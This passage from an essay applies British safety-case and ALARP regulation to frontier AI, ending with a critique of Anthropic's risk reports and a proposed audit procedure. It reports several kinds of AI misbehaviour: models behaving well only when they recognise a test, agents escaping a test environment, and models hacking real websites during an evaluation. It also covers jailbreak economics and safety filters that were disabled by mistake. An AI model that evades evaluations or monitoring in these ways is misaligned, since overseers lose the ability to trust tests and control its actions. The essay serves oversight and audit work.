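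Ziosi and colleagues exclude risk transfer from their definition of mitigation because it doesn't reduce harm. Developers therefore can't count a contract that makes customers responsible for misuse as a safeguard.

### The precautionary rule

HSE's withdrawn instruction also covered cases where the numbers were too uncertain to use. Where uncertainty was large, or the worst case could kill many people, it expected companies to adopt measures that were "prima-facie reasonable", meaning reasonable on their face. Inspectors would invoke the precautionary principle when two conditions held:

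- Evidence or a plausible causal explanation gave good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it was unlikely.
- The science was too uncertain for a cost-benefit analysis to rule out the measure with confidence.

Biological misuse of AI appears to meet both conditions. Loss of control appears to meet them too, because a plausible explanation can satisfy the first condition without any past disasters, and agents have already escaped from a test environment. The developer could not refuse the £500 million safeguard just because its preferred expert put the risk at 1 in 10,000.

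Cost-benefit analysis would still be useful for very cheap and very expensive safeguards. The next table assumes that a safeguard halves the risk of 100,000 deaths, that the yearly risk is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, and that the factor is 10.

| Yearly cost of the safeguard | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to £100 million | The developer must install it, even at the lowest risk estimate |
| Between £100 million and £10 billion | The answer depends on the risk estimate, so the precautionary rule applies |
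| Above £10 billion | The developer may refuse it, even at the highest risk estimate |

The middle band is very wide, and within it the precautionary rule replaces the calculation. The auditor asks whether a sensible person would adopt the safeguard without knowing the ratio, instead of whether the ratio is above 10.

Two auditors could also disagree about what is "prima-facie reasonable", because HSE did not define the phrase and its staff relied on discussion within a team and with the company. Affordability can't be the test, because ONR holds rich and poor companies to the same standard. A regulator could make the rule easier to audit by publishing a few questions: whether the safeguard has worked in tests against the danger in question, whether another developer already uses it, and whether there is a cheaper way to get most of the same protection. Auditors could answer all of these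 without estimating the probability of a catastrophe.

The instruction also included a stopping point, with HSE accepting that the risk was ALARP once neither the company nor the inspectors could identify another measure that was reasonable on its face. Without this limit, a precautionary rule could require companies to keep adding safeguards indefinitely. A developer under a similar test could show an auditor a list of the measures it had considered and its reason for rejecting each one.

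The rule works best for filters, monitoring, security and extra testing. It doesn't settle whether a developer should stop training more capable models for a year. People would disagree about whether such a pause is an obvious precaution or an absurd one, and no list of questions about test results would resolve that. The ministers who set the upper limit on risk should make decisions of that size.

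## How regulators review a safety case

A list of rejected safeguards is only useful if somebody competent examines it. In Britain, the operators of oil platforms, nuclear sites and the largest chemical sites must set out their reasoning in a safety case or a similar document, and a regulator's specialists test it. *Safety cases*, which the nuclear regulator, ONR, published for its inspectors in June 2026, gives the fullest current account of that review.

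### Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, condensate, a light liquid fuel, leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea. The explosion disabled the main power supply and the control room (Oil & Gas Journal, 1990). The disaster destroyed the platform and killed 167 men. A week later the government set up a public inquiry under the judge Lord Cullen (Hansard, 1990).

According to SPE's *Process Safety*, Cullen's two-year inquiry found catastrophic failures in how the platform's managers controlled risk. He also criticised the Department of Energy's safety inspectors. The government accepted all 106 of his recommendations. One of the main ones, according to Barrell (1992), was to make a single regulator responsible for offshore safety, with a separate division in HSE and its own specialist inspectors.

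Regulations made in 1992 required the operator of every offshore installation to submit a safety case to HSE. The safety case had to show that the operator had adequate systems for managing safety, and that it had reduced the risks from major accidents, or would reduce them, to the lowest level that was reasonably practicable.

### Acceptance, assessment and licensing

An offshore installation in British waters cannot legally operate unless the regulator has accepted its safety case. This rule took effect on 30 November 1995, according to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Later regulations kept it.

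Operators of the largest chemical sites submit a safety report instead. It must demonstrate that the operator has taken "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents, which HSE treats as the same test as ALARP. The regulators assess the report and tell the operator their conclusions, but they do not formally accept it. They can stop a site from operating if its precautions are seriously deficient.

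Nuclear operators need a licence before they build or run a facility. Each licence carries 36 standard conditions, and breaking one is a crime (McFadden, 2020, *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities*). One condition requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can also set hold points, where the operator must wait for permission before starting the next stage.

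In all three systems, the company remains responsible for safety after the regulator has agreed to its plans. Many workers misunderstood this in the early years. In a 1995 survey of 1,102 people on their way to offshore installations, more than one in five thought HSE had to write the safety cases.

### What the company submits

A nuclear safety case contains claims, arguments and evidence. ONR gives the example of a claim that nuclear fuel will stay intact, and so retain its radioactive products, during normal operation and foreseeable faults. The argument explains why the claim should be true, and the evidence might include engineering calculations, test results and records from similar reactors.

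Most safety cases consist of many documents. A summary report describes the plant, its main hazards, the safety measures and the remaining risk, and gives the overall argument that the risk is ALARP. Supporting documents contain the detailed analysis. The case must also produce instructions that people can follow, such as operating limits, maintenance schedules and training requirements.

ONR wants companies to point out the weaknesses in their own safety cases, including estimates that may be optimistic. Since June, it has also expected them to disclose where they used artificial intelligence to write or analyse the case.

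The ALARP argument should shape the design. ONR warns its inspectors about companies that decide first and have an ALARP argument "bolted on" at the end. The dates in the file can show this, as they can under the rule from *Edwards*.

### How inspectors examine it

Inspectors seldom have time to check a whole case, so they sample parts of it. *Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) advises them to decide what a good case should contain before they read much of the company's version. Otherwise they may follow the company's reasoning and miss what it left out, and omissions are often the most serious faults.

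An inspector then reviews the main claims broadly and picks a few subjects for close study, mostly where the danger is greatest or the technology is new or uncertain. Dallas recommends taking a "deep thin slice", following one narrow subject through every layer of the documents. For the claim about nuclear fuel, an inspector might trace a single temperature limit from the summary report to the calculation behind it, then to the experiment that validated the computer program. A mistake found this way probably has a cause that affects other parts of the case.

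Inspectors also compare the paperwork with the plant. Three or four samples are usually enough, and inspectors should choose them so that the company can't offer its best examples. If time runs short, they should take fewer samples rather than examine each one less thoroughly.

Companies sometimes answer an inspector's question with only an assurance that all is well. The inspector may accept this on a minor point, or when a competent person is stating a plain fact, but should record that person's name. If the whole case depends on the answer, the company must produce evidence.

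At the end, the inspector rates the formal submission:

- **Green** means that any shortfalls are minor, and the inspector recommends permission.
- **Amber** means a significant shortfall. ONR considers withholding permission.
- **Red** means a major failure. ONR withholds permission, and can order an operating plant to shut down.

ONR gives the company no credit in the rating for improvements that ONR had to push for after the company submitted the case. This is sensible because a company could otherwise send in a poor case and let the inspectors finish it.

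### Comparing the options

ONR calls the comparison of safety measures "optioneering", and expects the most rigour where the risk is new or complex or where no good practice exists. In its suggested process, the company defines the problem, identifies the people with a stake in it, sets up a study team and lists the legal requirements. It then lists the options, chooses the factors for judging them, evaluates each one, writes a report and records the decision. The record must include every option the company rejected and why.

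The company should start with the safest option and move to a less safe one only if it can show that the first is not reasonably practicable. In the pipeline example, the operator would have to justify rejecting the thicker pipe before considering the slabs.

The company must also consider partial versions of each measure. If the best option will take years to install, a simpler one may reduce the risk in the meantime.

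An inspector needs an independent way to identify what is missing from an operator's list of risk-reduction measures. HSE had consultants prepare a database of such measures for chemical sites, and another of their costs, so that its assessors could check whether an operator had overlooked something. Its guidance, since withdrawn, said that in most cases an operator could do something more short of closing the plant.

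### An example from Sellafield

McFadden describes real choices at Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England. A silo from the early 1950s holds radioactive waste, much of it flammable. The building has decayed, and nobody knows exactly what is inside because the records are poor.

The operator already pumped in argon to keep out oxygen and prevent a fire. Because so much depended on the argon, it added fire detectors and a powder system for fighting fires. It then had to decide how to get the waste out. Normal good practice would have been to remove it, treat it to make it chemically stable, and store it.

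| Option | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the waste in place | Refused | The building would decay further and a serious release would become more likely |
| Build a treatment plant first | Refused | Designing one for unknown waste would take too long |
| Lift the waste out with equipment on the roof | Refused | The weakened silo made the extra load too risky |
| Wait for a better way to cut the steel plates inside | Refused | Water jets could produce hydrogen, but the operator could limit the water and monitor the gas, while waiting would mean long delays |
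| Cut doors in the side, box the waste and store it untreated in a modern building | Adopted | It would remove the waste soonest, and treatment could follow later |

ONR judged the operator's overall ALARP position adequate, even though it departed from good practice. The installation stage needed ONR's formal permission, and so would testing the equipment with radioactive material. Testing without radioactive material did not need permission.

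An auditor can challenge something specific in each line of the table. For instance, an engineer could recalculate the load on the roof or ask how long a treatment plant would really take. But McFadden worked for ONR and was explaining its policy, so the paper is not an independent check on whether the decision was right.

The argument from delay also depends on the hazard already existing. Waiting made the silo more dangerous, but a company that delays a new reactor or AI model usually keeps the risk from arising.

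### Settling disagreements

Regulators and companies settle most disputes by correspondence. HSE's offshore inspectors sent companies "Issue Notes", ranked by seriousness. By the end of March 1995 they had sent 13 about problems that a company had to solve before HSE would accept its case, and 575 about problems that might prevent acceptance. Companies had resolved 545 of the 588.

If HSE's offshore division refused a case, the company could ask the members of HSE's governing executive to review the decision. No company had needed to by that date. The owner of one drilling rig withdrew its case after failing to show that the risks were tolerable, and stopped marketing the rig in Britain.

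Inspectors disagree with each other too. On chemical sites, HSE's managers settled differences within the assessment team, and ONR has its own procedure for differences of professional opinion. A company can challenge ONR's decision through judicial review. Dallas tells inspectors that they would then have to show that they acted as a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have. They need good records for such a review, and for any inquiry that examines their reasoning years later.

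A company may ask the inspector what to do to get approval. Inspectors can explain the law and give advice, but the company must be responsible for the solution, because an inspector who designed the safeguard would later have to judge their own work.

### What triggers a revision

A company must update its case when it modifies the plant, finds a fault in its analysis or learns something from an inspection or an accident elsewhere. It must also review the whole case periodically. It would need to give ONR a robust justification for leaving more than ten years between reviews, and may have to review the case sooner if equipment is ageing quickly or standards have changed.

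The review compares the plant with current standards and looks ahead at least ten years. ONR's typical timetable allows about a year from submission to its decision, and about three years for the company to complete the remaining work. If the company discovers a major danger, it must act immediately, without waiting for the review to finish. If it can't justify running the plant for the whole period, it must set a shutdown date and show that the risk is ALARP until then.

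### The Nimrod safety case

A complete set of documents can still be wrong about the main danger. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the investigation, and the government published *The Nimrod Review* in October 2009.

The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000. In a passage quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, the review calls it "a lamentable job from start to finish". It blames a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed that had little reason to look for ways it could catch fire.

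Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalled that the Ministry of Defence gave the whole job of preparing the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers at the Nimrods' base took no part, and very few of them knew that the case existed. The finished version left 40% of the risks open or poorly controlled, including the one that proved fatal. It did not address the lack of a fire suppression system in a compartment where fuel and hot pipes were close together. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint presentation.

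Haddon-Cave thought military safety cases in general had become too long, too obscure and too far from the people who used the equipment. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. He also warned about elaborate diagrams that start from the claim that a system is safe and branch down to the evidence, because an author can easily work backwards from that claim.

Haddon-Cave proposed keeping the method but calling the documents "risk cases", to remind authors that they were managing risk and should not assume safety. The armed forces and their regulator would write them in-house, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. The cases would be short, easy to understand and in proportion to the risk. In a statement that December, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the news that the ministry had accepted 80 of 84 recommendations, including one for a new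 independent airworthiness authority.

The new name did not last. *MASSC*, the manual of the military aviation regulator (MAA), still uses the term "safety case", although it has a chapter on the Nimrod case and other common mistakes. ONR gives its inspectors Haddon-Cave's list of shortcomings.

Haddon-Cave's most relevant finding here is that auditors tended to check the process and ignore the substance. Lord Cullen had already heard the same complaint at his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, where a former railway inspector said that audits tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether the safety case was adequate. The yearly check of whether Anthropic follows its own procedures also covers process rather than substance.

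Employees who write a safety case in-house may not want to report a problem that would delay their employer's project. ONR normally expects the company to have its own independent reviewers examine the case before submitting it, and ONR's inspectors then form a separate judgment.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

HSE's 1995 evaluation offers some fairly weak evidence. HSE looked at 13 offshore installations whose operators had estimated the risk before and after planned improvements. Across all 13, expected deaths fell from 4 to 1.19 a year, or about 70%.

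These were predictions by the operators and their contractors, and no one had yet compared them with actual deaths. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the improvement. The 13 installations, which HSE had picked because they had usable figures, covered only about 8% of the offshore workforce. HSE acknowledged that companies had other reasons to make changes, including the shock of Piper Alpha.

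HSE argued that many errors would cancel out in a before-and-after comparison. This is true if an operator overestimates the frequency of leaks by the same proportion in both figures. But if it overestimates how well a new safety measure will work, only the second figure is wrong, and the improvement looks larger than it is.

HSE traced some real changes to its reviews. In a small sample, about 10% of Issue Notes led to tangible safety improvements, and the rest produced clarifications or more information. Across the industry, the changes included better fire protection on a route to the lifeboats and six new mooring lines for a floating platform, costing between £10,000 and £8 million each. These figures leave out anything a company fixed before submission because it knew inspectors would look. HSE thought those earlier fixes might matter at least as much.

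In the survey, 72% of workers said that the requirement for an accepted safety case made them more confident that companies were managing the risks. Nine of the 21 companies interviewed said that the regulations had directly influenced their safety management. By the end of 1995 the regulations had cost the industry an estimated £1.2–1.4 billion.

Every installation had to comply by the same deadline, so there was no group without safety cases to use as a comparison. A quarter of a century later, *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, a paper by Ibrahim Habli and others, was still asking how far safety cases meet the needs they are supposed to serve, and which methods researchers could use to find out. I think the offshore evidence shows that a review can make companies fix particular dangers, but the evidence can't show how many accidents the system has prevented.

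### What a good review needs

The regulator needs technical staff. In the sample of Issue Notes, about 45% concerned engineering and 40% concerned hazard analysis, which a general auditor would struggle to assess. Only 15% were about management systems. ONR hires outside specialists, but its own inspectors make the decisions, so they must understand the specialists' advice.

Inspectors also need access to the site and the legal power to insist on it. The Nimrod case shows why, since an aircraft's design documents reveal little about its condition after decades of flying. An AI inspector would similarly have to test the model that customers use, with its filters running, rather than rely on the developer's description.

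HSE found that some companies submitted their offshore design cases too late for its comments to have much effect. Design details emerge only as a project develops, so a case with enough detail to review tends to arrive after the important decisions have been made. Reviews are easier when designs stay the same. ONR saves time on new reactors by letting a company use the previous plant as a template, if the overall nuclear risk is low and the company takes account of anything learned since. An AI developer could also reuse parts of an earlier case, but it would have to show that the old arguments still held given the new model's abilities.

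Finally, reviewers need data on accidents and near misses. Lord Cullen said in a 2018 speech that he was struck by how often warning signs had come before major accidents. Fuel leaks in the Nimrod fleet during the 1970s and 1980s did not cause alarm. Even with many years of offshore records, HSE still listed the quality of risk models and data as an unresolved problem in 1995, giving ship collisions as an example.

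When data are missing, a company can sometimes collect them in small steps. Sellafield's operator planned to take waste from one compartment of the silo first, learn what was in it, and adjust its methods before opening the others. This works only if the first step is small enough that a mistake would not be catastrophic.

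## What a safety case for an AI model can show

Frontier AI developers lack the kind of operating records that support a nuclear safety case, so they have to rely mostly on tests, often of a model only a few weeks old. Even so, developers have begun to publish arguments that their models are safe enough, and auditors can already examine some of them.

### From a proposal to published reports

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers write a safety case for each model before a major decision, such as its release. A reviewer would examine the case and pass it to whoever makes the decision, such as the company's board or a regulator. Everyone would assume the model was unsafe until the case showed otherwise.

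Besides arguments and evidence, the proposed case has an objective, which defines "safe enough", and a scope. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds, such as who can use the model and which safeguards are running. In the paper's sample case, the yearly chance that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths must be below one in 10 million. That is a hundred times stricter than HSE's limit for 50 deaths would be if it were lowered in proportion to the higher number of deaths.

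A safety case also has to justify the capability thresholds in the company's safety framework by explaining why a model just below a threshold is safe enough to release without the extra safeguards.

Google DeepMind included safety cases in its February 2025 framework. According to a passage that Collman and colleagues quote, a model that reaches a dangerous level of ability can go on general release only after a company body judges its safety case adequate. OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a model's risks and the company's safeguards against them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats such documents as implicit risk assessments.

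Anthropic has gone further. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed whether the company's models might act against its intentions in ways that contributed to a catastrophe, and judged the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". The company's regular risk reports, which began in 2026, cover all its models, including those it uses only internally. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

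### A claim about biological weapons

Suppose a developer claims that its model gives a novice no material help towards a biological weapon. The simplest way to support this claim is with an inability argument, that the model couldn't give such help even with its safeguards removed. The developer lists the abilities that would make a model dangerous, sets a limit for each, and presents test results below every limit.

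Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows this argument working for one model and failing for another. In a trial, people had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group could use the internet, and other groups had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Help available | Score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
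| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic's limit was 2.8 times the internet-only score of 25%. Sonnet 4 would have stayed below that limit even at the top of its range, but the top of Opus 4's range was 76%, about three times the internet-only score. Although every participant who used Opus 4 made critical errors, Anthropic was no longer comfortable ruling out the need for stronger safeguards. It has since applied them to every model at least as capable as Opus 4.

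For those models, the February report argues that the safeguards block the help:

1. A novice would need months to make a weapon and would ask the model dozens of questions.
2. The novice would therefore need a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) that worked on nearly all those questions without making the answers much worse.
3. Such jailbreaks are rare.
4. Other routes, such as stealing the model or misusing the account of a customer whom Anthropic has exempted from the filters, are unlikely to succeed.

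The evidence for the third step is fairly good. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new jailbreak of this kind, and more than 100 hackers a month have been looking for them. It also hires firms to search criminal markets. Between May 2025 and the February report, it learned of no publicly known jailbreak that worked this broadly, although it took longer than it had hoped to fix those that testers reported privately.

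The first step is weaker, because Anthropic admits it has no confident view on whether a novice could get a detailed plan in one session and then carry it out alone. In its own trial, two days with Opus 4 improved people's plans considerably, which gives some reason for concern. An auditor should examine this step first, because a jailbreak that lasted only a day would matter much more if a day was enough to get such a plan.

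*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes claims that a system is safe outright from claims that it is safe only under certain constraints. Anthropic makes the second kind of claim about its stronger models, so an auditor also has to check that the filters the claim depends on were running.

### Measures that a developer refused

A developer can argue that its risk is acceptable without mentioning a cheap safeguard that it left out, but an ALARP argument needs a list of the measures the developer rejected, like the list ONR expects. The February report has no such list, but it mentions three decisions that would belong on one.

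| Measure | Decision | Anthropic's reason | What an ALARP auditor would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search past conversations for jailbreaks | Made it a lower priority | The results were not "actionable enough" | The cost, and how many jailbreaks it found |
| Extend the filters to cover all the uses that might help make novel weapons | Held back | It could slow beneficial research in the life sciences | The risk it would remove, and whether a narrower filter would work |
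| Repeat the planning trial with Claude Opus 4.6 | Not done | The trial is expensive, and the model already had the stronger safeguards | The cost, and whether a higher score would have led to more safeguards |

The decision on novel weapons deserves the most scrutiny. Anthropic doubted that it could reduce this risk to a very low level and still pass a cost-benefit test for society, but it gave no figures. The research lost to wider filters would not count as a cost under HSE's rules, because people outside Anthropic would bear it. Anthropic also seems able to take a partial measure, combining wider filters with more exemptions. It already exempts vetted users from its existing filters, including up to 10,000 at one life sciences company, so an auditor would ask why it could not do this.

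The report also concludes that Anthropic's development and release of models as a whole "pass a societal cost-benefit test". Its reasons are that the risks are low and that a leading developer can do a lot of good, for example by making safety practices cheap enough for others to copy. But SFAIRP applies the test to each missing safeguard separately, so a company could be right about its overall benefit to society and still have left out a filter it should have installed.

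### The objection from safety engineers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by researchers at the University of York, argues that work on AI safety cases borrows the name from older industries but leaves out much of the method. Its main criticism is that most AI cases start too late. Developers test a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing alarming. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers make throughout development, and the tests before release are only one part of the safety argument.

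This matters for ALARP because some safeguards are practical only at an early stage. A developer can remove dangerous biology from the training data before training a model, but removing that knowledge from the model afterwards is much harder. The York researchers want a safety case to cover development, release and later monitoring, with a log of hazards and a record of what the developer did about each remaining risk. Anthropic's February report covers a little of this. In it, the company says it removed some training data to make its models less dangerous, and warns that someone who stole a model might be able to undo the effect with further training.

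The paper also finds weak reasoning in published examples. One template offers evidence for the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" without an argument connecting the two. A low score on a hacking test doesn't prove that claim unless the developer explains why a dangerous model would have scored higher.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had already made a more basic objection in 2025, arguing that safety cases make people reason worse. He thought developers should concentrate on gathering evidence and publish risk reports instead. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* replies that a proper safety case consists largely of evidence about risk, which the developer gathers throughout development. The Nimrod case supports Greenblatt's concern, since it shows how easily people can build an argument around a conclusion they already hold. But a risk report also needs an argument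 to connect its test results to its rating.

In the York proposal's example, a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, then adds another kind of safety training to reduce the remaining risk. As a side effect, the model flatters its users more, which the developer may accept. The example gives no costs and doesn't explain why the developer may stop there. Under a SFAIRP duty, a regulator or court could overrule the developer's decision to accept a risk.

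### What the tests can miss

Collman and colleagues point out that a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. If a model fails a virology task, another user might still get it to succeed with better instructions, additional software or further training. An inability argument needs an upper bound, so it depends on a safety margin like the one in the EU Code.

A further problem with tests of a model's behaviour is that models sometimes show signs of distinguishing a test from ordinary use, which is known as evaluation awareness. Anthropic's draft prospectus for investors lists models' awareness of monitoring among the obstacles to assessing their safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

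An invented example shows how much a good test result can be weakened if models recognise the test. Suppose one model in ten has a dangerous tendency, safe models always pass, and the test catches 90% of dangerous models that can't tell it is a test. A pass then lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. But if dangerous models recognise the test four times out of five and behave well when they do, the test catches only 18% of them, and a pass lowers the chance only to about 8%. Running more tests would not help much if models could recognise them all by the same clues.

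The August report argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines its evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that this awareness would undermine the evidence much more if the model were dangerous, which is the case the tests exist to catch.

Records of past failures can't fill the gap. According to *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models misused to develop biological weapons* (Zimmermann, 2026), Anthropic said in September 2026 that no company had yet publicly shared evidence of potential misuse of its platform to develop biological weapons. A clean record would not prove much either. If 1,000 similar models each ran for a year without a catastrophe, we could be 95% confident only that each model's yearly chance of causing one was below about 3 in 1,000. Supporting the limit of one in 10 million in Buhl and colleagues' sample case would take about 30 million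 model-years without a catastrophe.

### The filters that were not running

Anthropic's February argument depended on its filters, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on any traffic through the platforms where people rate and test the company's models. A setting meant only for internal use had disabled both the blocking and the logging. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to the platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and many of the vendors had no process that could stop even a low-skilled attacker.

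The February report described a check that should have caught this kind of fault. Anthropic regularly sent the same test prompts to its own service and to two cloud providers, to confirm that filters blocked the same content on all three. But the check did not cover the feedback platforms, because Anthropic had not considered them a source of risk. It has since raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

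Anthropic then had a Claude model search the conversations for harmful biology. The model flagged 1,197, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring, but staff could not catch anything the model had failed to flag, and the sample of 30 is consistent with misuse in up to about a tenth of the 378. Anthropic concluded that other, similar problems had become more likely.

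An auditor could have found this fault by listing every way to reach the model and sending a test prompt through each one, which would have required no new science.

### How confident should a reader be?

Buhl and colleagues ask developers to state their confidence in each claim as well as in the conclusion. Anthropic's August report does some of this for misalignment, meaning behaviour that is unethical, illegal or contrary to the company's rules for the model. Mowshowitz sets out the calculation behind it, which adds up the following product for three kinds of misalignment:

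risk = probability that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The three kinds are misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that appears in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. The report expresses the terms in phrases such as "very unlikely", "low" and "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Nobody can multiply these phrases, and one auditor might take "somewhat likely" to mean 55% while another takes it to mean 80%.

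The terms also depend on one another. Suppose there is a 1% chance of widespread misalignment that no test has detected, and safeguards prevent 90% of the harm. The product of the first and last terms is then 0.1%. But a model that got past every test would probably also get past much of the monitoring. If the safeguards prevented only 20% of the harm, the product would be 0.8%. Mowshowitz rejects Anthropic's claim about widespread misalignment for this reason.

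There is also direct evidence that Anthropic's monitoring can miss incidents. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation that unintentionally gave models internet access 141,006 times, and in which they hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

An auditor could not have derived the final rating from Anthropic's published argument. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low" for misalignment, but it chose "low" because incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. The Next Web reports that senior staff disagreed about the change. Caution was the right choice, but the rating would be easier to audit if Anthropic gave a range for each term and named the claims that would fail together. Anthropic already does the latter in one place, where it notes that many of its other claims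 would fail if its models were better at hiding their reasoning and actions than it believes.

### Keeping a case up to date

Nuclear operators can leave up to ten years between full reviews. Anthropic plans to publish a risk report every three to six months, but its models change faster than that. In February its most capable model was Claude Opus 4.6. By August the company had the stronger Mythos 5 and an unreleased model that was still more capable. Anthropic based its 2025 pilot report on evidence up to 20 August and published it ten weeks later.

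One solution is to build an expiry condition into the case. The sample case in *Safety cases for frontier AI* allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and connect it to other software, and for some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer must write a new case. An auditor can check this condition, although someone still has to predict how much a year of better prompting will improve the model.

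Anthropic also updates its safety arguments by comparing new models with ones it has already assessed. It judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, so it gave Opus 5 the same level of protection as an earlier model, Opus 4.8. It also released Claude Fable 5.1 with the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. This saves a lot of work and is reasonable if the earlier assessment was sound, but any error in that assessment carries over to each new model. The comparison also needs tests that can still distinguish between models, and some of Anthropic's clearest tests no longer register improvements.

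The claim can change too. In February, Anthropic said that its models could not "significantly help" well-resourced groups to make novel weapons of extreme destructiveness. In August, it said that they might give such groups significant help. By then it had changed the threshold to whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, and it judged that its models could not. Both reports placed the models below the threshold, so a reader who checked only that result would have missed the change.

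The new wording may well be a better measure of danger. But Anthropic had by then reached the fifth version of its policy in under five months, and Mowshowitz argues that companies should face a much higher bar for changing a threshold they are about to cross. A regulator could require a verdict under both the old and the new wording whenever a developer changes a threshold.

### Which claims hold up today

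A safety case can support narrow claims that an auditor can recheck. For example, it can show that a weaker model such as Sonnet 4 scored well below a limit, that the filters were running on every listed service on a given date, or that 100 skilled people tried for a month to get past the filters and failed.

Anthropic treats Opus 5 as able to help people make known biological weapons, so it can't claim that the model gives a novice no material help. It can instead try to show that a novice will get little help while the filters are running and no broad jailbreak is available. This claim is useful if the safety case covers every route to the model.

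No developer can yet show that its model's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is below one in 10 million, rule out a dangerous tendency that appears only outside tests, or prove that its list of threats is complete.

An ALARP argument is more achievable than any of these. For catastrophic risk it would still depend on judgment, but a developer already knows which safeguards it considered, what they would have cost and why it rejected them. It could include this information in its next report without waiting for better tests.

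## Records and checks that would make the duty auditable

An auditor can benefit from what a developer knows about the safeguards it rejected only if the developer writes this down before the decision, in a form that other companies also use. The procedure proposed below combines the British practices described so far, and no regulator has adopted it for AI. A developer would keep seven records for each major decision about a model.

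| Record | Evidence required | Test the auditor applies | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards considered | A dated list of ways the model could cause mass harm, including any that staff raised and managers dismissed | Compare it with the regulator's list, published research and the developer's incident log | A known danger is missing |
| Limits applied | The upper limit on risk, the capability thresholds or event limits that stand in for it, and the test results | Check that someone fixed the limits before the results came in, and rerun a sample of tests | The developer moved a threshold as a model approached it, or left no safety margin |
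| Good practice adopted | Each item in the relevant codes, with proof that the safeguard is running | Send test prompts through every route to the model | A filter is off on one route |
| Further measures considered | Every option, including partial versions, starting with the safest | Compare it with rivals' safeguards and with proposals from the developer's own staff | An obvious measure is missing |
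| Reason and figures for each refusal | The cost, the benefit as a range, the source of each number and the disproportion factor | Redo the arithmetic, check costs against the accounts and vary the doubtful inputs | The developer gives no figures, or only the lowest estimate of risk |
| Accountable person | A name, a signature, a date and any written dissent | Interview that person and the staff who disagreed | The person signed after the event, or had no power to stop it |
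| Events that reopen the assessment | Measurable triggers, an expiry date and a log | Compare the log with test results and incident reports | A trigger occurred and nobody reopened the assessment |

The hazard list would fill a gap, because most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, according to Ziosi and colleagues. It should include dangers that managers dismissed, because some organisations leave out risks they would rather not acknowledge. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research finding that, before the Fukushima disaster, formal compliance in Japanese nuclear governance coexisted with "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge.

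An auditor should be able to follow one hazard through all seven records. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires something somewhat similar, in that developers must document and trace their work throughout the software's life. For an AI model, the auditor might start with the theft of its weights, find the security measures that address it, see which stronger measures the developer rejected, and then talk to the person who signed the rejection.

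Kierans and colleagues argue that good documentation reduces a responsible company's legal exposure, though developers may worry that a victim's lawyers will use a written refusal against them. The argument seems right under the British duty, where the company bears the burden of proof.

### A refusal to delay a release

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 17 March. Its biology testers ask for another month to look for jailbreaks that work over very long conversations, and the developer refuses. All the figures in this example are invented.

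The developer expects sales of £110 million during that month. Records from earlier delays suggest that customers would make £70 million of those purchases later, so the delay would cost £40 million. To estimate the benefit, the developer multiplies three numbers:

1. **The chance that the extra month would find a serious jailbreak.** Longer testing found one in one of the last 12 rounds. Because 12 is a small sample, the developer uses 1 in 3.
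2. **The chance that someone would otherwise use the jailbreak to start an epidemic before the developer fixed it.** Five outside experts give answers from 1 in 5 million to 1 in 50,000. The developer uses the highest.
3. **The number of deaths.** The developer assumes 100,000.

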